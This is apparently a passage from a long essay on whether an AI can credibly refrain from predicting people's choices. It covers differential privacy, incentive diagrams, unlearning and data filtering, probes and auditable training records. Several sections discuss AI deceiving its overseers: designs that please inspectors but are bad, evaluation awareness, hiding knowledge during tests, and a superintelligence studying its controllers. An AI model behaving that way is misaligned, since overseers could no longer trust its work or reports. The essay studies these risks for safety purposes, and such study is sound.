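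An AI can also learn from records while hiding what any one of them contains. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this exact. Let *D* and *D′* be any two databases that differ in only one person's record. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

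A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing Ana's record can't make any result more than about 10.5 per cent likelier. A result that had a 10 per cent chance with one version of her record has a chance between about 9.05 and 11.05 per cent with the other. Suppose someone thinks Ana's record is equally likely to say that she once turned down a job or that she didn't. Whatever result he sees, his estimate of the chance that it says she did must stay between about 47.5 and 52.5 per cent.

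These guarantees weaken with use, because the epsilons add up. Fifty results at 0.1 each give a total of 5, and e⁵ is about 148. In the worst case, the fifty results could raise the same person's estimate from 50 per cent to 99.3 per cent.

Suppose a chain of hospitals has records of 10,000 candidates who asked about local schools before deciding, and 7,500 of them took the job. To publish this number with ε at 0.1, the chain can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10. Changing one record changes the count by at most 1, and this noise hides a change of that size to the degree ε requires. The published count will be wrong by 10 on average, so it might be 7,489 or 7,512. Anyone who reads it still learns that about 75 per cent of people who ask about schools accept, and if Ana asks about schools, they can forecast that she is 75 per cent likely to accept.

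That forecast would be almost the same if Ana had never been in the database. Differential privacy hides what her record adds, which is almost nothing beyond what the other 9,999 show about people like her. Even if she keeps her own data from the hospitals, she can't withdraw the data of everyone who resembles her. An AI trained on millions of other lives with perfect differential privacy could meet her for the first time, pick up the four cues about her lease, her job and the schools, and predict her answer with 98.8 per cent confidence.

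### When an AI has a reason to learn a fact

Withholding data from an AI is more likely to keep working if the AI would gain nothing by obtaining the data anyway. Under the assumptions of Good's theorem, free information never has negative value for an ideal agent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for when its value must be zero.

They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some points in the diagram stand for facts, one for the agent's decision and one or more for its reward. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent knows the fact when it decides. Suppose that an AI has to choose on Wednesday whether to advertise Ana's post again. Its designers will reward it if the hospital fills the post without paying for an advertisement it didn't need. The main part of the diagram looks like this:

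Ana's plans → Ana's answer on Friday → reward ← the AI's decision

Her plans also affect whether she renews her lease. The AI knows about the lease, so a second chain of arrows runs from her plans through the lease to the decision.

We can test whether the AI could gain by learning Ana's plans by adding an arrow from her plans to its decision. We then look for a route from her plans to the reward that avoids the decision and anything else the AI already knows. (The full rule also covers routes on which two arrows point at the same fact.) The route through Ana's answer meets this test, so this design can give the AI a reason to learn her plans, even though it already knows about the lease.

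The designers could remove the AI's incentive to learn Ana's plans by having it wait until Saturday. It would then know her answer, and knowing her plans would give it no further information relevant to the reward. But the hospital would lose three days in which it could have looked for someone else. The designers could instead reward the AI for something that doesn't depend on her answer, such as writing an accurate advertisement, but then it would have no reason to care whether the ward has a nurse.

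Taking information away from an AI can give it a reason to learn something else. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses an AI to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. If the AI can see the school, learning the applicant's race would not improve its predictions, but those predictions depend indirectly on race. If the university hides the school to prevent this, the AI could predict better by learning the applicant's race. Similarly, an AI that is not allowed to look at Ana's lease could gain more from hearing that she had asked about schools.

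The same diagrams can show when an AI has a reason to steer people, which is when a route runs from its decision through something about a person to its reward. For example, an AI rewarded for clicks might show people posts that make them more emotional, if emotional people's clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the AI for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. The AI would then gain nothing by changing those opinions, but this remedy depends on having a good model of the user.

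The test has limits, which they acknowledge. It can't measure how strong a reason is, and the designers have to know which things affect which. It also tests what an AI would gain by learning, not what it already knows. A language model learns a great deal about people from its training text, whether or not its later tasks reward it for using that knowledge.

### AI without human models

The strongest way for an AI to refuse to forecast people is to lack the ability. In 2019 the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* for more work on advanced AI that doesn't model people. Their main reason was that modeling people makes an AI's work harder to check.

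Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that people ask an advanced AI to design a city's transport system, inspect the design, and think it looks good. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, the design probably looks good because it is good. If the AI also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it might have produced a bad design that appeals to the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. Suppose that half of the designs an AI might offer are good, and that inspectors approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design is then 90 per cent likely to be good. If the AI's knowledge of people leads inspectors to approve 80 per cent of the bad ones, that likelihood falls to 53 per cent.

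They also worried about mistakes in building the AI. If the sign of its objective were accidentally reversed, an AI that knows what people value could do much more harm than one that knows only about puzzles. Only a small change would be needed to turn an AI that predicts people well into one that manipulates them. And a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". If so, forecasting Ana could harm the model of her even if it didn't harm Ana.

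None of these reasons is that forecasting people fails to respect their freedom. A search found no one who proposes that a superintelligence should not forecast people for that reason.

Kumar and Garrabrant had doubts about avoiding human models. It isn't obvious how people could use an AI that knows nothing about them. A transport system is for passengers, so even describing the task of designing one reveals facts about what people need. Abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. And people rarely manage to write down everything they care about, which is why researchers want AI systems to work out what people mean. Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all, and that designers should probably decide early which to do.

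Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated worlds, because an AI trained on human writing and video would be much more likely to develop models of people. Most developers have since done the opposite, and the leading systems of 2026 are language models that learned from human writing. They are now used even for tasks that have little to do with people, such as mathematics. De Neufville changed his mind about their forecasting partly because they had solved important open problems in that field. In some fields, narrower systems can learn without human data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself.

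Garrabrant later gave a different main reason for avoiding human models. He thinks people may eventually be able to look inside an AI and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. He is much less hopeful that they could tell whether an AI thinking about people means to help or manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agrees that the second distinction is harder to draw but is more optimistic that people could draw it. He also points out that if people check how an AI reasons, as well as its results, their feedback will teach the AI about people.

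Shah's most serious objection concerns superintelligence. A system that knows only science might be safe while it is slightly cleverer than people, because it could not deceive them without understanding them. But a far more capable system that had its own goals and wanted more resources would have a reason to study the people who control those resources, and it might learn so quickly that its original ignorance would protect nobody. Removing an ability from a system that already has it is also difficult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current methods of unlearning (altering a trained model to remove specific knowledge) fail after a few steps of further training by someone who wants the knowledge back.

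### Whether an AI can understand wishes without forecasting choices

To serve people, an AI must understand what they want, and that understanding seems to be most of what it needs to predict their choices. If it can't understand what people want without predicting what they will choose, then an AI that declines to make those predictions can't help them either.

In simple cases, it is easy to know what someone wants without predicting it. A waiter, for example, learns what a customer wants by taking the order. An AI could likewise ask Ana whether she would like help with the job application, and wait for her answer. In the influence diagram, asking her removes the path that would otherwise give the AI a reason to investigate her. This works if she knows what she wants, can put it into words and has time to answer.

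Most requests leave more for the listener to work out. Suppose Ana asks the AI to find her a quiet flat near the hospital. To understand her, it has to predict that she would turn down a flat above a nightclub, and probably also one beside a railway line. An AI that couldn't make any such predictions would not know what she meant by "quiet". So it can't understand her wishes without being able to predict at least those choices that follow from them.

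The knowledge most useful for steering people is often separate from knowledge of what they want. A recruiter can know that more people accept the same offer when it is made by telephone, and still not know what any of them want from a job. An AI could know that Ana wants regular hours and a short commute without knowing that she finds it hard to refuse people on the telephone.

Park and colleagues' results give this distinction some support. Hours of interviews about people's lives and opinions made the simulations much better at predicting their attitudes, but no better at predicting what they did in games with real money. The evidence is limited because the games were artificial and the simulations generally tended to be too rational. A better model might predict from the same interviews how generous each person would be.

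The two kinds of knowledge are also hard to separate in training. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from what they approve of when asked. Developers can't observe the first directly, so they train AI systems on what people say, choose and approve. An AI can learn both what Ana wants and when she gives in from the same data.

People sometimes want an AI to know their weaknesses. A man trying to stay sober may want it to notice that he usually drinks on Friday evenings after a bad week, and to suggest something else to do. The AI is then forecasting his choice, and it may draw on the same knowledge a whisky seller would want, but it doesn't wrong him, because he asked for this help. To give it, the AI must be able to forecast people like him, and it will still have that ability when it talks to Ana, who hasn't asked for a forecast. It can choose not to use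 the ability with her, like Willard's God, who could look at the future and chooses not to.

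## Whether an AI's ignorance can be produced and checked

If an AI can forecast what Ana will do but chooses not to, she has only its word that it hasn't. Its developers could instead try to build an AI that lacks the knowledge to forecast her, and give her evidence that the knowledge is missing. Researchers have tried to keep dangerous biology, medicine and the events of the last century out of language models. These subjects are all much easier to mark off than knowledge of people.

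### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model learns from text, so the simplest way to keep it ignorant of a subject is to remove the text about that subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their strictest filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a list of suspicious words, which came to 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

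In the standard multiple-choice test used to measure this ignorance, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second test, which measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without presenting the answers together. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and their ignorance withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they could still use the information when given a passage containing it.

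A finer filter removes single tokens and keeps the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trained on data with medicine filtered out and biology kept. The largest scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a model need not know a subject well to learn to decline questions about it.

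O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training text, but this gave no clear benefit and often increased filtered models' knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a different addition to filtering. They removed medical documents from the training text, and after every 50 steps of ordinary training they adjusted the model to do worse on some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

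| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

For the larger model, suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to regain than filtering documents alone did. But regaining it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training text, so someone with the right documents could undo the ignorance with little additional training.

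Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tried to make a 13-billion-parameter model ignorant of events after 1930 by training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The model predicted descriptions of later events less well than descriptions of earlier ones, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. But it still had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get into the training data when a modern document carries the wrong date or an old book has a new introduction.

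### Removing knowledge afterwards

Retraining a large model without some of its data is expensive, so developers often try unlearning instead. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) explains why this often fails. Most methods mask an ability without removing what produces it, so even a little training on unrelated text can bring it back. A model may also rebuild the lost ability from harmless knowledge it still has. Barez and colleagues consider unlearning best suited to removing specific data, such as one person's records, and poorly suited to controlling broad abilities.

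Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested how much a model can rebuild after unlearning. They suppressed 20 well-known algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. When asked directly about an algorithm, the models revealed nothing about it 90 to 96 per cent of the time. On programming problems that called for the suppressed algorithm, the three models succeeded in 6.6, 30.1 and 35.2 per cent of attempts on average without hints. Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model, and those that were recovered tended to be simple. Step-by-step hints raised the averages to between 46.6 and 73.2 per cent.

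It is hard to tell whether a model that succeeded had reinvented the algorithm or had never fully forgotten it. This matters for anyone trying to keep a model ignorant, because more thorough unlearning would prevent only incomplete forgetting.

Models can work out some facts that nobody has told them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document named the city, but the models could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and its food. They were unreliable on more complicated tasks, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both attempted, which suggests that more capable models are better at this kind of inference.

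The same possibility complicates the results on filtering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that safe data can support a task even after a developer removes all the harmful data about it. It also argues that a model may be slow to relearn a subject for reasons other than missing information. The slow relearning that O'Brien and colleagues observed is useful to anyone worried about misuse, but it doesn't by itself show that the model lacked the knowledge.

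### What carries over to knowledge of people

Facts about one private person are the easiest to keep from an AI. Ana's name might appear in a few dozen documents, and a developer could find and remove most of them. This would keep the AI from knowing her history but, like differential privacy, would not stop it from predicting what she will do based on what it knows about other people. Apart from leaks, talkie's training data contains nothing about anyone born after 1930. But it includes books, newspapers and court cases full of people making decisions, and a more capable model trained on the same data could presumably work out how an expiring lease might affect someone's decisions.

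General knowledge of people is much harder to remove because it is in almost everything that people write. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of the documents on an unwanted subject in a collection of a billion. If 1 per cent of the collection is about that subject, 100,000 documents slip through and make up about 0.01 per cent of what remains. If instead 90 per cent of the collection reveals something about how people think or behave, 9 million slip through and make up about 8 per cent of what remains. The filter would also remove nearly nine tenths of the training data.

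The damage to other abilities would probably also be worse. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppressing medicine harmed the models' knowledge of biology more than their general knowledge, because medicine and biology overlap. Knowledge of people overlaps with language, as Ana's request for a quiet flat showed.

Filtering out medical content worked better as models grew larger, but more capable models also seem to be better at inferring what is missing. The medical experiments don't show which effect would be stronger for knowledge of people.

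An AI's ignorance at the end of training also may not last once it is in use. The filtered biology models could answer from a passage someone showed them, and an AI that talks to Ana keeps receiving new information about her. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that language models form internal representations of users' social characteristics from hints such as their names, jobs and preferences. Filtering can't prevent this unless it also removes the general knowledge needed to interpret the hints.

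### Not answering and not knowing

An AI that says nothing about Ana may be ignorant, or it may be withholding what it knows. Some unlearning methods reward ignorance and withholding equally. Zhao and colleagues trained their models by rewarding answers that were readable and disclosed nothing about the algorithm, so a model that remembered it perfectly but never mentioned it would have received the full reward. They also found that preventing models from writing an algorithm's name, without changing what they had learned, reduced their success at recovering the algorithm by 19 to 39 per cent.

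A test can reveal knowledge more easily than it can prove its absence. If an AI reports something about Ana that it could not have guessed, it must have got the information from somewhere, but an AI that reports nothing may still have the knowledge, and a different question might have brought it out. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that supposedly forgotten facts were often easier to recover with indirect questions than with direct ones. An examiner who asks only direct questions is therefore likely to underestimate what a model knows.

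Suppose Ana thinks it is equally likely that an AI has a hidden model of her and that it doesn't. A test would expose such a model 80 per cent of the time. If the AI passes, the probability that it has one falls from 50 to about 17 per cent. But if an AI with a hidden model would recognise half of such tests and conceal what it knows in those, passing lowers the probability only to 37.5 per cent. If it would recognise every test, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

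Some AI systems seem to recognise tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. These signs make the model's good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though they don't show that it was hiding anything.

### Looking inside the model

Inspectors could instead look at what happens inside the AI. A common tool is a probe, a simple program that learns to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes on Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B to read a user's age, gender, education and social status. The probes were right 91 to 98 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user.

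*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that this evidence is weaker than it looks. A program that counted short sequences of words and letters in the same conversations, without using a language model, also scored 91 to 98 per cent. The "users" were role-played, and their wording revealed who they were meant to be. The probes might therefore have been detecting only that wording, which would leave traces in the model's activity whether or not the model inferred anything from it. Likewise, a probe that can read Ana's age from her cues doesn't show whether the model put those cues together or only registered each one. The paper adds that its result doesn't show that the model lacks a picture of its user.

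A better method is to change the supposed belief and see whether the model behaves differently. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) did this with several families of language models. Altering a model's supposed belief about the user's intentions changed whether it refused the same request. This is good evidence that the models had beliefs about their users and acted on them.

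An inspector who finds no model of Ana has learned less, because the inspector may have looked in the wrong place. According to Barez and colleagues, abilities tend to be spread across a network's parameters, and researchers don't fully understand how the parameters relate to the concepts they represent. Garrabrant hoped that people would one day be able to tell whether an AI is thinking about people at all. Present systems that talk to users are probably doing so most of the time, so inspection is more likely to expose a false claim of ignorance than to confirm a true one.

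### Records of training

Suppose a hospital promises Ana that it has removed her record's influence from its AI. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an expert could not determine whether this is true by examining the AI's parameters alone.

A training step usually takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average. Suppose Ana's record would raise a certain parameter by 4 and the other record in her batch would raise it by 6. The average is 5, the same as for two other people's records that would raise it by 3 and 7. Nobody can therefore tell from the finished parameter whether Ana's record was used. Real models have far more parameters, but Thudi and colleagues showed that substitute batches can reproduce a real model's training steps to within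 a small error. A dishonest company could thus leave its model unchanged and claim to have unlearned a record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove unlearning only by showing that it followed a suitable procedure, which outsiders must be able to audit.

They compare the company to someone who has built a castle from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back, the builder could leave the castle standing and hand over an identical brick that another friend lent. This seems fair if the bricks are identical. Ana might likewise have little to complain about if her record had made no difference to the AI. But if the company chose the substitute records only because they mimic the effect of hers, those records don't show that it would have built the same AI without her record.

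*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the problem as two contradictory claims, that a model was trained on a given example and that it wasn't, which appear equally valid. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) replies to Thudi and colleagues that suitable substitutes are extremely rare in realistic data. A cheating company would have to use very unusual examples, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. This would make cheating harder, but the auditor would need to see the batches the company claims to have used. The reply therefore supports Thudi and colleagues' view that the evidence has to include the training procedure.

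The company could also falsify its records. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that controls the whole training process and can alter its own logs. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, offer a partial remedy. Their software records a short fingerprint of the data and the parameters at each training step. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. The software also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change in the parameters. An auditor can then ask whether the trainer used a particular piece of data.

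If the software repeated one step in a hundred, a trainer who falsified 300 steps would escape this check about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), but one who falsified only ten would escape it about 90 per cent of the time. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model of 2 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 19 per cent longer and use at most 11 per cent more memory. The guarantees assume that the trainer can't break standard cryptography or tamper with a protected program running on the trainer's own machines. They also cover fewer kinds of cheating when the auditor can see only the finished model and not its training data.

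Such records could show that an AI never trained on Ana's file, but not what it had inferred from other people's files or whether it worked out last Tuesday that she was going to take the job. Checking that would require records of the AI while it was in use. A log of the files it opened could show that it never opened hers, but it would be much harder to show that the AI drew no conclusion from what she told it herself.

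### Leaving the information with someone else

People can make their ignorance believable without anyone having to read their minds. A politician can put her investments into a blind trust, where a trustee buys and sells them without telling her what she owns. Voters then have to trust the trustee and believe that the two don't discuss the investments, but they don't have to judge whether she would favour her own shares. The arrangement is weakest at the beginning, because the politician knows what she put in. An AI that learned about Ana before the hospital locked her file away would be in the same position.

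In a blinded drug trial, someone assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo and keeps the list from the patients and their doctors. The doctors may still guess from side effects who is getting the drug, as an AI might guess Ana's plans from her lease. But they can't look at the list just because they are curious. If a patient falls dangerously ill, the person holding the list can reveal that patient's treatment and keep the rest secret.

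This suggests a better way to let an AI look in emergencies. The agent in Ana's hospital had trouble keeping to its rule because it judged each case for itself. If somebody else held her file, a colleague who reported a near miss could ask that person to release it, and the agent would not have to resist temptation. O'Brien and colleagues propose something similar for dangerous biological knowledge. A company could leave it out of its model and keep it in a database that the model may consult only when working for trusted users.

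The comparison with a drug trial is limited because the trial's secret is a list that somebody can lock away. A forecast of Ana's decision doesn't exist until someone makes it, and the AI may be the only one able to make it. Other people can't hold the forecast for the AI, though they can withhold the evidence it would need to make one.

Blinded trials also protect against bias by assigning treatments at random. When recruiting, the hospital could likewise toss a coin to decide whether the AI writes to a candidate or telephones her at home. The AI might still know that Ana finds it hard to refuse people on the telephone, but it couldn't choose to call her for that reason. It could still steer her by what it says. Ana could check how the hospital tossed the coin without understanding anything about the AI.

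### Believing a superintelligence

A superintelligence would gain nothing from ignorance in a game like Chicken unless the other side believed it was ignorant, and the other side might be people much less able than it is. Tests would be poor evidence of its ignorance, because a system that understood people far better than they understood it could probably recognise their tests and answer as an ignorant system would. Inspecting its internal activity would help only if people could interpret what they found, and some of its concepts might have no counterpart in human thought.

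Checking records depends less on the inspectors' ability. An auditor with a computer and the right data can repeat a training step without understanding what the model learned from it. People could also confirm that they had never given the superintelligence a certain file. But the more capable the AI is, the less they can tell about its ignorance from what they have withheld. A hospital might hide Ana's lease and job applications without realising that the times she answers messages reveal nearly as much.

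How credible a superintelligence would be when it says "I have not looked" therefore depends on what it means. If it means that it hasn't opened Ana's medical file, the hospital can check its own records. If it means that it hasn't predicted whether she will take the job, people would need evidence about everything it has computed since it first heard of her. If it means that it can't predict people at all, they can usually refute the claim by having a sensible conversation with it.

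The agent's conduct could provide some evidence of another kind. At the original stakes, an agent without forecasts would pay 1,000 to have the work of a hundred nurses like Ana checked, while one with perfect forecasts would pay only 300. An agent that goes on paying 1,000 is evidently not using forecasts to save the hospital money. But a dishonest agent would lose little by wasting the hospital's money, and might be using its forecasts for something else.

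All of this evidence would be stronger if people began collecting it before the AI became superintelligent. A system that controlled the computers storing its records could alter those records, and one that could talk a trustee into anything could get whatever files the trustee held. If the records began only after the AI had studied people for years, locking the files away would not make it forget what was in them, as with the politician's shares.
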